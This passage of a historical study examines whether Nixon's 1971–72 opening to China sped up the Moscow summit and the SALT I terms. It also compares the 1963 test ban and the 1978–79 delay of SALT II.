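An hour later Nixon gave congressional leaders a quite different explanation. He said the most important advance was the agreement on Berlin. When Senator John Stennis asked why the Soviets had become friendlier, Nixon gave several reasons, including the rough balance in weapons, the weak Soviet economy and Soviet concern about "their neighbors". He was also assuring the leaders that he had decided not to play the two Communist powers off against each other, and claiming that he had just done so successfully would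 have contradicted that assurance.

Sonnenfeldt, who attended the summit for Kissinger's staff, agreed that the approach to China was supremely important in hastening the summit. Shevchenko, the Soviet diplomat at the United Nations in 1969, later helped prepare for the summit and then defected. He wrote that by 1971–72 Soviet leaders wanted the meeting at least as much as the Americans did. He thought China was part of the reason, but also that a new generation of Soviet military leaders hoped SALT would reduce spending and give them time to catch up technologically.

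Soviet documents offer less support for Kissinger's view. Burr, working from the Russian foreign ministry's files, concluded that the trip had greatly worried the Soviets, and Dobrynin later wrote that he felt the Americans and the Chinese had outplayed his government. Yet on 17 July he had advised it to resist pressure. If the Politburo followed this advice, its members must have seen the August invitation as something they had intended to give anyway.

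Dobrynin's explanation on 29 July would fit this. It also suited his advice, since a government that wanted to hide its anxiety about China would naturally say Berlin had been the obstacle. But he had been linking Berlin to the summit since the spring, before he knew that Kissinger was going to Beijing, so he did not invent the condition afterwards.

The dates are consistent with both explanations. The Soviets confirmed the summit on 10 August, before the four powers signed the Berlin agreement in September, so Soviet leaders did not wait for a signed text. They may still have waited until they were confident of getting one. Kissinger had delayed the Berlin talks to protect his trip and let them speed up four days after Nixon's broadcast. Within a week, the Soviets therefore had both a new reason to worry about China and a better prospect of an agreement on Berlin.

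Dobrynin's conduct at the lunch on 19 July makes it more likely than not that the China announcement had some effect. The Berlin issue does not explain why he wanted Nixon to visit Moscow before Beijing. He also expressed regret about the lack of warning, against his own advice to show no weakness, although he may have meant it partly as a reproach. The announcement probably made Soviet leaders commit themselves sooner and more firmly. How much sooner depends on whether Dobrynin's claim about Berlin was true. If it was, an invitation would have followed by about September anyway, and the announcement brought it forward by only a few weeks.

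A book chapter on the Channel, *"Playing a Game," Finding a "Lever"*, offers a reason why such a small concrete change could still have mattered to Nixon and Kissinger. It describes triangular diplomacy as mostly an attempt to influence the perceptions and emotions of Communist leaders, and an anxious ambassador was the kind of result the Americans wanted. According to the chapter, American officials began to talk of playing the Communist leaders off against each other only after the contacts with China had started to succeed in April and May 1971.

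### Why Nixon went to Beijing first

Kissinger told Dobrynin on 19 July that if the Soviets had accepted a September summit in Moscow, the Americans would have put off the Chinese summit until much later. He had an obvious motive for making the Soviets regret their answer, and in June he had been leaning toward holding the Beijing summit first. But he and Nixon had spent months asking for a Moscow summit and would have found it awkward to refuse one. The Moscow summit probably would have come first if the Soviets had agreed to September.

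In October Nixon gave congressional leaders a firmer reason, saying that he would have lost the Chinese trip if he had gone to Moscow first. Chinese leaders had long accused the two superpowers of settling world affairs between themselves, and a president who arrived in Beijing after signing agreements with Brezhnev would have appeared to be doing that. The argument makes sense, but it is hard to reconcile with Nixon's earlier request for a September summit. He must either have been willing in June to risk the Chinese trip or have seen the danger only later.

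Nixon also said the Soviets had not objected to the order of the visits, and Rogers remarked that they had not had a chance to. In fact, Dobrynin had asked Kissinger to reverse the order.

The State Department historians were too generous in thinking that the sequence of events allowed Nixon and Kissinger to say, correctly, that they had been seeking a Soviet summit in good faith. The historians had no access to Nixon's presidential papers. The Soviets had made the summit depend on the Berlin talks, and the June recording shows Kissinger delaying those talks while he considered the advantages of not going to Moscow that year. Still, he had offered September, and Soviet leaders could have accepted. By holding out for Berlin, they lost the chance to receive Nixon before China did.

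### How the date moved to May 1972

The main proposals for a date in 1971 and 1972 were these:

| Proposed date | Who proposed it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1971 | Kissinger, by June 1971 | The Soviets said that September did not seem possible |
| Spring 1972 | Kissinger, as the only alternative to September | Brezhnev invited Nixon for the spring |
| November or December 1971 | The Soviets, on 5 July | Kissinger considered these months inconvenient |
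| Before Nixon's visit to Beijing | Dobrynin, on 19 July | Kissinger refused |
| July 1972 | The Soviets, according to Nixon | Nixon thought it too close to the American party conventions |
| 22 May 1972 | The White House, on 11 August | Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on it later that month |

Nixon told congressional leaders that the Soviets had set the date, but Haldeman's diary suggests that the White House picked the day, within limits that both governments had already accepted. Because Nixon was to visit Beijing first, he could not go to Moscow before the end of February, and he had to be back well before the conventions that summer. A visit in late May met both requirements. It also fell in the season that Kissinger had mentioned to Dobrynin before anyone in Moscow knew of Kissinger's trip to Beijing.

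The summit was pushed back about half a year from November or December. If China had frightened Soviet leaders into hurrying, the date should have become earlier instead. On 19 July Dobrynin did try to bring the summit forward, but American policy toward China prevented it. That policy may also have ruled out the earlier Soviet offer of November or December. Kissinger did not tell Dobrynin at the lunch why those months were so inconvenient, but in June he had been considering a presidential visit to Beijing in October or November.

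Kissinger was content with the later date and wrote afterwards that the Americans would not have been well prepared for an earlier one. A SALT agreement might not have been ready either. On 12 October Nixon told congressional leaders that he was aiming for an agreement that year but that it might not come until the next. Kissinger told his staff the same day that both sides would now expect an agreement by the time the leaders met.

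## From Beijing to Moscow: the final terms and the summit of May 1972

When Nixon arrived in Beijing on 21 February 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had still not agreed on two large parts of SALT: whether the freeze would cover submarine missiles and how many missile-defence sites each country could have. In early April, Soviet leaders were still asking to leave submarines out. They agreed to include them later that month, when Kissinger was in Moscow and the summit was only a month away. If Nixon's visit to Beijing had frightened them into accepting worse terms, they should have given way on both points soon after it.

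### What the Shanghai Communiqué said about other countries

At the end of Nixon's visit, the American and Chinese governments issued the *Joint Communiqué of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China* (1972), usually called the Shanghai Communiqué. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it lists the two sides' differences and then some shared principles. They agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that each opposed efforts by any other country or group of countries to establish it. The clause does not name the Soviet Union, but PBS calls it a "not-so-thinly-veiled reference" to that country.

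The two governments also said that neither would negotiate on behalf of a third party or make agreements with the other aimed at other states, which gave Soviet leaders some formal reassurance. The communiqué condemned major countries colluding against others or dividing the world into spheres of interest, which reflected the Chinese fear of a deal between Washington and Moscow. It did not promise military help or mention SALT. Soviet leaders could not know what Nixon and Zhou had said in private, and may have feared something worse than the published text.

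### Submarines before and after Beijing

At first the Soviets argued that submarine missiles lay outside the May 1971 bargain. Later they demanded compensation for including them, because American submarines could use bases closer to their targets. They also complained that the United States wanted to freeze their programme while planning a new class of submarine.

In January 1972 Dobrynin explored with Kissinger whether to leave submarines until after the first agreements, or to limit the total number of submarine missiles and let each side replace old land-based missiles with new ones at sea. The United States had first suggested such replacement in 1970, and it became the basis of the final agreement. A briefing paper by Kissinger's staff, published by the Office of the Historian, says Dobrynin made these approaches "with the summit in mind, and your trip to Peking approaching". This is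 some evidence that China mattered before the visit, but the staff were guessing at Soviet motives and also mentioned the Moscow summit.

Dobrynin told Kissinger on 15 February, six days before Nixon reached Beijing, that it would be hard to explain in Moscow why a freeze would not simply stop a Soviet programme while the Americans prepared a new one. According to the Office of the Historian, he expected the Soviet military to strongly oppose such a deal.

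The talks progressed somewhat in the month after the visit. On 17 March Nixon briefly joined a meeting between Kissinger and Dobrynin, and late in the month Brezhnev wrote that his government would study the American position on submarines. By early April he had also accepted a three-year freeze, instead of the 18 months the Soviets had originally proposed.

On 6 April, more than five weeks after Nixon left China, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow had concluded after careful study that it would be very difficult to include submarines. He proposed making them the first item in the next round of talks. The day before, the Soviets had made an offer on missile defences that would have let them defend Moscow and half as many ICBMs as the Americans were defending, with the right to defend the other half after three to five years. Sonnenfeldt thought this was, if anything, worse than the Soviet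 proposal of December, according to the Office of the Historian.

The Politburo may have needed time to react to the Beijing visit, and Dobrynin may have been holding out for better terms. Brezhnev's March letter fits that explanation. Still, the fullest Soviet statement in the weeks after the visit was a refusal on the most important open issue.

### Kissinger's secret trip to Moscow

North Vietnam had invaded the South at the end of March with weapons from the Soviet Union and China. Nixon wanted Soviet help in stopping the offensive, and on 20 April Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow. In an extract from his memoir *White House Years* published in *Time*, Kissinger recalled telling Brezhnev bluntly that the offensive threatened the summit.

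Brezhnev made two offers on SALT. Under the first, each side could have two missile-defence sites, one protecting its capital and the other an ICBM field. He dropped the Soviet demand to defend as many ICBMs as the Americans did, which would have required more sites. In the second, he accepted a limit on submarine missiles. The United States would stay at its existing level, and the Soviet Union could have up to 950 missiles on about 62 modern submarines.

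Both offers had American origins. Early in April Smith had been ready to offer two defence sites each if the Soviets moved on submarines. Kissinger later explained to Soviet officials how the figure of 62 had arisen on the American side:

- The Americans estimated that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern submarines in service or under construction.
- Replacing the missiles on older submarines would bring the number to 48.
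- Replacing the oldest Soviet ICBMs, the SS-7 and SS-8, would bring it to 62.

Brezhnev was therefore accepting a formula that Kissinger had given Dobrynin. His acceptance was still an important change, because sixteen days earlier Dobrynin had wanted no limit on submarines at all.

In *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1972), sent from Moscow on 24 April, Kissinger told Nixon that the progress was "100 percent due to the private channel". According to Kissinger, Brezhnev said that Nixon's few words to Dobrynin on 17 March had made the Soviets consider the substance of the submarine issue for the first time. Nixon would have liked to hear this, but Kissinger could also have claimed that the Beijing visit had broken the deadlock, and he did not. He did compare the two summits, telling Nixon that the draft communiqué for Moscow was much stronger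 than the one from Beijing.

His account of the sequence also points to the approaching summit. The two governments agreed on his trip on a Wednesday, and Semenov left the Helsinki talks for consultations that Saturday, 15 April. When he returned, he hinted that Moscow was reconsidering its position on submarines. The prospect of Kissinger's visit, and of a summit without an agreement to sign, seems to have forced a decision in Moscow. China may have made Soviet leaders value the summit more, but that influence would date from the previous July, so it does not explain why they changed their position in mid-April.

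In Moscow, Brezhnev made another request that concerned China more directly. He asked to see Kissinger alone and proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree not to use nuclear weapons against each other, which he called a "peaceful bomb". Kissinger later wrote that such an agreement would have provoked strong reactions in NATO and China, because it would have looked like an American surrender or a plan for the two superpowers to run the world. He deflected the proposal, and Brezhnev did not withdraw his offers on SALT. The Soviets were evidently willing to settle the missile terms without an arrangement that would have damaged American relations with China.

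In a second *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, this one to Haig, Kissinger said he had arranged with the Soviets to leave some SALT issue open so that Nixon and Brezhnev could settle it in person. He added that the Soviets had had "a hell of a time understanding what I was after". He also stopped further discussion in Helsinki so that Smith and Rogers could not claim the breakthrough. Some issues were therefore deliberately left for the summit to give Nixon credit in an election year.

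### The mining of Haiphong

On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's ports, including Haiphong, through which Soviet supplies arrived. The summit was two weeks away, and Brezhnev had to decide whether to receive a president who was blockading a Soviet ally.

The summit and the American election both affected when Nixon wanted to strike the Hanoi–Haiphong area. In a memorandum of 30 April, published in *Summit in the Balance*, a chapter of State Department documents, he told Kissinger that they had to strike that weekend or probably not at all before the election. A later strike, he wrote, would be too close to the summit. He expected to be unable to act during the summit and for a couple of weeks afterwards, and by then the Democratic convention would be only three or four weeks away. He also worried that Congress might restrict him.

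In the same memorandum Nixon said he would cancel the summit himself unless the situation in Vietnam improved substantially by 15 May or the Soviets promised a joint effort to end the war. Haldeman opposed cancelling. On 4 May the Treasury secretary, John Connally, agreed with Haldeman and convinced Kissinger that they should leave the choice to Moscow. According to another extract in Time, Connally thought cancelling would gain Nixon nothing at home and doubted that the Soviets would cancel.

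Others were less confident. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of a meeting before the mining, Sonnenfeldt said the Soviets would probably cancel the summit. On 12 May Kissinger still put the chance that they would not cancel at only "slightly better than 50–50", according to the Office of the Historian. He told Nixon that if they did, they would need at least 18 months to return to the same position with the United States. If he was right, a cancellation could have delayed the signing of SALT I to late 1973, so the Soviet decision that May mattered more to the date than anything the delegations were discussing.

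### Why Soviet leaders did not cancel

The best contemporary account of the Soviet debate is the CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), finished on the day Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreements. It draws largely on newspapers, official travel and the list of speakers at a party meeting, with no record of the Politburo's discussions, so its account of who opposed whom is partly guesswork.

The Soviet government's statement on 11 May committed it to nothing. The same day its foreign trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, visited Nixon in Washington. When reporters asked whether the summit was still on, he replied, "Was there any doubt?" Despite this public calm, Soviet leaders seem to have argued considerably in private. Aleksandr Shelepin, a Politburo member, postponed a trip to Norway because of "unforeseen circumstances", and the Soviet Union took the first steps toward a show of naval force near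 Vietnam.

The CIA analysts thought that Brezhnev had decided by about 15 May to go ahead with the summit. That day *Pravda* ended a month of silence about it by printing brief reports on American preparations. On 19 May the party's Central Committee approved Brezhnev's foreign policy and a lesser job for Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader and the most outspoken critic of détente. Shelest lost his post in Ukraine on 25 May, while Nixon was in Moscow.

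Brezhnev had chosen the speakers carefully, and most were his supporters or had little political influence. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that an intercepted message suggested Brezhnev had used the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, to justify his military policies, including SALT. Brezhnev was politically secure enough to hold the summit, but he had needed Grechko's support.

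A more specific reason for Soviet restraint was that Brandt's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland were before the Bundestag, the lower house of the West German parliament. His government had survived a no-confidence vote there by two votes on 27 April. The CIA analysts judged that Brezhnev had staked even more prestige on the treaties than on the summit. A break with Washington could have strengthened the opposition in Bonn just before the vote on the treaties.

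The Americans were also helping to get the treaty ratified. On 29 April Kissinger asked Dobrynin what Brezhnev would like them to say to Rainer Barzel, the West German opposition leader. On 9 May, the day after the mining announcement, he told Dobrynin that he had been in touch with Brandt's adviser Bahr and with Barzel, and that the treaty would be ratified by the next evening. But the Soviet ambassador in Bonn appeared to change his government's position on a Bundestag resolution about the treaty, and the vote slipped by a week. The ambassador later blamed the mistake on confusion in Moscow over Vietnam.

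The Bundestag did not approve the treaties until 17 May, so Soviet leaders had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington for the nine days after the mining announcement. That reason was weaker in the five days between the vote and Nixon's arrival, when they had less to lose by cancelling the summit. But by then Brezhnev had committed himself, and the vote had made his policy look successful. Retreating would have handed a victory to Shelest and his other critics. Patolichev's visit showed that trade was another reason to go ahead, though it is hard to see why trade would have been decisive in those particular weeks.

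Fear of China could have led to the same decision. If Brezhnev had cancelled the summit, China would have been the only Communist great power to receive Nixon that year, and the Americans might have moved closer to it. Soviet leaders could also tell their critics that the Chinese had welcomed Nixon during the same war. The released text of the CIA study, which has some deletions, does not mention China in its account of the debate. But this omission proves little, since China had been a worry for years and needed no new comment.

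The Soviet leadership's decision to go ahead after the mining therefore shows how much it wanted the summit, since doing so damaged its standing with Hanoi and among Communists at home. In June, US government analysts of foreign media still saw strains with North Vietnam and found *Pravda* defending détente against unnamed critics (FBIS 1972). But the episode is poor evidence that China was the reason. The German treaties and Brezhnev's own position would also explain the Soviet behaviour, and more direct evidence links them to the decisions of mid-May.

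### The last night of bargaining

Nixon reached Moscow on 22 May with the submarine limits unfinished. The two sides still disagreed about how many submarine launchers the Soviet Union could have before it had to scrap an old launcher for each additional one. A higher number meant the Soviet Union would have to scrap fewer old launchers.

On 17 May Dobrynin gave Kissinger the text of new Soviet instructions to the delegation in Helsinki, which Kissinger forwarded to Smith (Kissinger 1972). The instructions put the starting point at 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, or 768 launchers. The Americans did not believe the Soviets had that many modern boats and proposed 740 launchers, including about 100 on the older nuclear-powered H class and diesel-powered G class, which carried three missiles per boat.

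Kissinger and Gromyko discussed submarines at about 5:20 p.m. on 25 May, joined by Leonid Smirnov, a deputy premier who dealt with weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records their exchanges. Earlier, three months after Nixon's visit to Beijing, Dobrynin had asked privately whether the two sides could drop submarines from the agreement altogether. Kissinger had put the question to Washington, where the secretary of defence, his deputy, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all rejected the idea. They said the limit of 950 missiles had to cover every type of submarine and that it would be better to delay the agreement than to accept less.

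Just before they broke off so that Kissinger could go with Nixon to *Swan Lake*, Smirnov said that the 740 included missiles on all nuclear submarines, and therefore the 30 on the H class. When the talks resumed at 11:30, only the G class and the size of missile silos remained unresolved. Kissinger offered to leave the old missiles on G-class boats out of the count, as long as any modern missile put on them would count. He also asked to limit increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 percent, to make it harder to replace light missiles with heavy ones. Gromyko would not accept either proposal that night, and they parted at 12:32, expecting to sign on Sunday 28 May at the earliest.

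The two sides met again at 11:15 the next morning for 70 minutes, according to the Nixon Library. Nixon and Brezhnev signed that day after all. Both of Kissinger's proposals became part of the agreement. The rule on modern missiles is in the protocol to the Interim Agreement, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* reproduces.

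To reach 950 modern launchers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 310 old ones if both old classes were counted, as the Americans wanted, or 182 under its own count of 48 submarines. The final terms required it to scrap 240, close to halfway between.

Both governments gave something up to finish on time, though Kissinger later denied that the Americans had hurried to meet their own deadline. He wrote that "we used Brezhnev's own deadline to bring pressure on the Soviets". The Soviet acceptance on Friday 26 May supports him, since Kissinger had been willing to wait until Sunday, and Brezhnev had said firmly in April that he wanted to sign during the visit. But the White House had also planned the ceremony for that Friday, and Kissinger had offered less on the G-class submarines than the four officials in Washington called essential.

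### The terms, and who gave way

The agreements allowed each country the following forces:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, by American count | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before replacement begins | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defence sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |

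The Interim Agreement only barred new construction of ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 and gave no figures for them. The ceilings on submarine launchers did not raise either side's total, because each new launcher above the starting number had to replace an old one. The Soviet Union would have about 2,360 launchers in total and the United States 1,710.

Brezhnev justified the Soviet lead in submarines by adding nine British and French boats to the 41 American ones. His government claimed the right to build another submarine for each one the allies added. Kissinger told him that the Soviets could say this on their own behalf but that the United States could not negotiate for its allies. The Soviets made the claim in a formal statement. The Americans rejected its reasoning, but the agreed figures stayed the same, so Brezhnev got the numbers he wanted.

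After February the Soviets stopped trying to leave submarines out, and their freeze grew from three years to five. How much they lost depends on what they would otherwise have built. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes*, the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones in five years. On that estimate, the limit of 62 stopped about 20 submarines. But the notes were meant to defend the agreement, and even according to them, the Soviets might not have intended to build more ICBMs than they already had. The same could have been true of submarines.

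The Americans stopped insisting on more missile-defence sites than the Soviets. They agreed that the Soviet Union could build a site to protect its ICBMs, and received the right to defend Washington, which they were unlikely to use. They also accepted a large Soviet lead in submarines and left out the old G-class missiles. Shortly before the summit they were still trying to ban mobile ICBMs and to define how large a "light" missile could be. They obtained neither and had to state their own view of both. The Soviets eventually accepted the American figure for the power of large radars, after claiming to have misunderstood it.

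Soviet leaders therefore made one important concession after the Beijing visit, in April, and received a lot in return. The other late changes were compromises that two governments with a signing ceremony scheduled might have made regardless of events in China. The Beijing visit may well have made Brezhnev keener to host Nixon in Moscow on time, but there is little sign that it made him accept tighter limits on Soviet missiles than he otherwise would have.

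## Two comparisons: the 1963 test ban and the delay of SALT II in 1978–79

Two other nuclear agreements help test what the events of 1969 to 1972 suggest about China's influence. In July 1963 the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests while its talks with the Chinese Communist Party were collapsing. In December 1978 the United States announced full diplomatic relations with China. Six days later, a meeting began that American officials expected to finish SALT II, the successor to SALT I, but it ended without an agreement. Soviet leaders were hostile to China both times, so hostility alone cannot explain why they signed quickly in 1963 and held back in 1978.

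### The test ban and the party talks

The long argument over a test ban was mostly about inspection. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check tremors that might have been underground tests, and Khrushchev had offered two or three visits a year. Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water are much easier to detect from a distance, so a ban on those alone needs no inspectors. The United States and Britain proposed such a limited ban in August 1962, but the Soviet government refused it.

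On 10 June 1963 President John Kennedy announced that senior envoys would meet in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted the idea of a limited ban, a response the Arms Control Association calls surprising. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived on 14 July. The next day Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, agreed to go ahead without them. According to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev had wanted a non-aggression pact alongside the treaty but did not press Harriman for one. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

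A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping, then a senior party official, was in Moscow for part of this time. It came on 5 July to discuss the two parties' differences and left on 20 July without settling any. By then each party had published a long attack on the other, the Soviet one on the day Harriman arrived.

Khrushchev had accepted a limited ban three days before Deng's delegation reached Moscow, so the failure of the party talks did not cause his main concession. But he could already see that the quarrel was getting worse. The Chinese had protested three times about Soviet talks with the Americans on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, most recently on 6 June, according to a September memorandum, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes, 1963). A treaty with the West would have lost Khrushchev Chinese goodwill while he still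 hoped to repair the alliance, but he had little left to lose once the Chinese were attacking him in public.

Khrushchev might also have used the treaty against the Chinese. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested on 18 July that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, which would isolate China on a subject that mattered greatly to poorer countries. Harriman had some evidence for this from Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*. A year earlier, Zhukov had told him that world opinion would force China to join a test ban. Now Zhukov said that "all 130 countries" should join, which would put China under heavy pressure from the developing world, particularly Africa. Harriman still thought his theory too vague to affect his negotiating tactics. After the talks he was more confident, and told reporters that Khrushchev had wanted to show the Chinese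 that coexistence with the West could "produce some results", according to Real Time 1960s' *Harriman Nuclear Test Ban Received in Moscow With Real Rejoicing*.

There were other reasons to sign. The limited ban removed the demand for inspectors and allowed both superpowers to go on testing underground. The two governments had come close to war over Cuba nine months earlier. Khrushchev opened his first meeting with Harriman and Hailsham by talking about the burden of military spending, as Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records. Kennedy's advisers could see that Khrushchev was eager to sign. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that the Russians would accept American wording on one disputed clause if the United States waited. This evidence does not show how much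 of Khrushchev's eagerness came from the dispute with China.

The treaty also made the quarrel worse. On 31 July the Chinese government denounced it as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", in a statement quoted by Taiwan Today. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, thought Deng's delegation may have broken off the party talks because Harriman was in Moscow. If so, the test ban negotiations helped to cause the break that supposedly explains the treaty.

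### Harriman's questions about the Chinese bomb

On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. The next day Harriman wrote to him that the two superpowers together could compel China to give up its programme, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Defense Department a list of ways to force China into a test ban. According to Burr and Richelson, the options ranged from propaganda and diplomatic pressure through sabotage, blockade and conventional air attack to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who forwarded the study, called open military force unrealistic, partly because China might sign under pressure and then break its promise. But he thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether China fought back or gave in.

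The Americans first approached Dobrynin. At lunch on 17 May, Bundy proposed a private exchange of views about the Chinese programme, but Dobrynin turned the conversation to the multilateral force, an American plan to give West Germany and other NATO allies a share in a fleet of nuclear missiles. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, concluded that Moscow would never help against China unless Washington dropped or greatly changed this plan. His paper set out a series of steps that ended in joint air strikes. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the force as part of an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Harriman therefore went to Moscow unable to offer the concession the Soviets most wanted in return.

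On 15 July Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against the Chinese programme. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind or had not decided what he meant. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a remark by William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, as a sign that Kennedy's officials were interested even in arranging with Moscow an "accidental" bombing of Chinese nuclear facilities.

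Harriman raised China whenever he could, without success. Khrushchev told him that a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained", because countries without them shouted the loudest. He also said that he could not help isolate China while France refused to join the test ban. In talks that July, as Hughes reported, Khrushchev compared a Chinese bomb to the British and French ones and doubted that China would test one within a year or two, though it did so fifteen months later. At one point he even claimed that Chinese missiles would make things easier for the Soviet Union by strengthening the Communist side.

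Some of this was probably bluff. Khrushchev was evasive when asked whether China might use its bomb against the Soviet Union. Hughes thought that the Soviet leaders strongly opposed a Chinese bomb and perhaps dreaded it, but expected many years to pass before it became a serious force. They had already withdrawn their advisers and stopped their nuclear aid, so they had little left to try short of drastic measures. Burr and Richelson add that Khrushchev could hardly have discussed action against another Communist country with Americans, since some of his colleagues were already unhappy about the open quarrel.

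The test ban is limited evidence about SALT because Khrushchev, though willing to sign a treaty that isolated China, refused Kennedy's invitation to join the United States in action against it. The Soviet build-up on the Chinese border had not yet begun. The United States and China were also still enemies, so he did not need to forestall an American opening to Beijing. At most, the split made agreement with the West politically easier for him. That supports a link between the split and arms control, but one that did not depend on triangular diplomacy.

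### From American offers to Soviet ones

The Americans tried again in September 1964, shortly before the first Chinese test. According to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but saw possibilities for joint action with the Soviets, and Bundy met Dobrynin at the end of the month. The Soviets again showed no interest.

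By 1969 a Soviet official was asking the Americans how they would react to an attack on the Chinese sites. After the 1970 proposal about provocative attacks, Brezhnev returned to the idea at later summits. In June 1973 he tried to draw Nixon and Kissinger into an implied alliance against China. The following summer, on the Black Sea coast, he suggested to Nixon that each superpower help the other if anyone attacked it or its allies with nuclear weapons. Nixon gave an encouraging but noncommittal answer, and Brezhnev repeated the proposal to Kissinger in October 1974, after Nixon resigned.

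Brezhnev never got this commitment, but he did not hold up the arms talks to get it. In November 1974 he met Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, at Vladivostok, and they agreed on the outline of SALT II, under which each country would have the same total number of missile launchers and bombers. Brezhnev dropped the demand, set aside in 1971, to count American weapons based near Soviet territory. This was a larger concession than any that followed Nixon's visit to Beijing. The State Department historians, in the study held by the Reagan Library, credited Kissinger's preparations in Moscow and Soviet hopes of a good start with the new president.

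Those historians also found that Soviet leaders brought up China at all six summits between 1972 and 1979. The results still varied widely. Brezhnev made important concessions on missiles at Vladivostok but none at Helsinki eight months later, when the two sides were arguing over the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles.

### Recognition of China and the Geneva meeting

Four years after Vladivostok, SALT II was nearly complete. President Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, was to meet Gromyko in Geneva on 21 December 1978 to settle the last points. American officials hoped a summit could follow as early as January.

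Carter was also completing secret negotiations with China. Vance had expected to announce the result on 1 January, after seeing Gromyko. Fearing a leak, Carter moved the announcement up to 15 December, while Vance was in the Middle East. He announced that the United States and China would exchange full recognition on 1 January and that Deng, now the most powerful figure in the Chinese government, would visit Washington at the end of the month. The two countries' joint statement repeated the Shanghai Communiqué's clause against "hegemony", which Soviet leaders took to be aimed at them. Carter told an interviewer that Brezhnev's reaction had been very positive. On 21 December the Soviet news agency, TASS, publicly corrected him, pointing out that Brezhnev had objected to the clause.

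In Geneva, Vance and Gromyko made good progress at first but did not finish. One obstacle was the encryption of missile-test data. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its designers. A foreign government that intercepts these signals, known as telemetry, can estimate the weight the missile carries and the number of warheads it releases. SALT II was to limit both, and to allow each side only one new type of ICBM. If the Soviet Union encrypted the signals, the Americans might not be able to tell a permitted modification of an old missile from a new type.

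The two sides already accepted that some encryption should be illegal. They disagreed about how to say so:

- A rule against encryption that impeded verification would leave each side free to encode everything else.
- The side doing the testing would choose what to encode, and the other side could not easily prove that the hidden data mattered.
- A complete ban would give away technical secrets that had nothing to do with the treaty.

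Vance and Gromyko nearly agreed on wording. Officials in Washington thought it was too vague and wanted Vance to name a recent Soviet test as an example of what the treaty would forbid. Gromyko refused and also raised other unfinished matters, including cruise missiles. The meeting ended on 23 December without a treaty or a date for a summit.

### Whether China caused the delay

Vance thought that the announcement about China had damaged his chances. The timing supports his view, since Gromyko's attitude hardened within days. Brezhnev would also have had an obvious reason to wait. A January summit would have brought him to Washington in the same month as Deng, and his critics might have thought he was hurrying to Carter because the Chinese had frightened him. Soviet leaders may also have feared looking weak in 1969, when they left the American offer to open SALT unanswered during the border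 crisis.

However, the American instructions on encryption also changed during the meeting, and Gromyko had grounds to refuse a demand that singled out a Soviet test, whatever Carter had said about China. The disputes were also real. If the Soviets had only been looking for an excuse to delay, they could have closed the remaining gaps quickly once the Chinese visit was over, but they did not.

The events of early 1979 make the two explanations harder to separate. Deng was in the United States from 28 January to 5 February. He publicly called for a common front against the Soviet Union and privately told Carter that China intended to attack Vietnam. Vietnam had signed a treaty with Moscow in November and invaded Cambodia, China's ally, in December. Carter advised Deng against the attack. Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February, twelve days after Deng left, and Soviet leaders could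 easily suspect that he had obtained American consent. The Chinese had withdrawn by 16 March.

Meanwhile, the revolution in Iran deprived the United States of the listening posts it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests. The loss, which was unrelated to China, made telemetry more valuable to the Americans and made senators more doubtful that anyone could verify the treaty. Vance and Dobrynin kept negotiating throughout China's war with Vietnam. On 9 May the administration announced that the main terms were settled, and Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June.

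A rough division of the time shows how much of the delay China could explain:

| Period | Length | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December to 16 March | 83 days | Recognition, Deng's visit and the war; encryption and other disputes over terms |
| 16 March to 9 May | 54 days | Mostly disputes over terms |
| 9 May to 18 June | 40 days | Final drafting and preparation for the summit |

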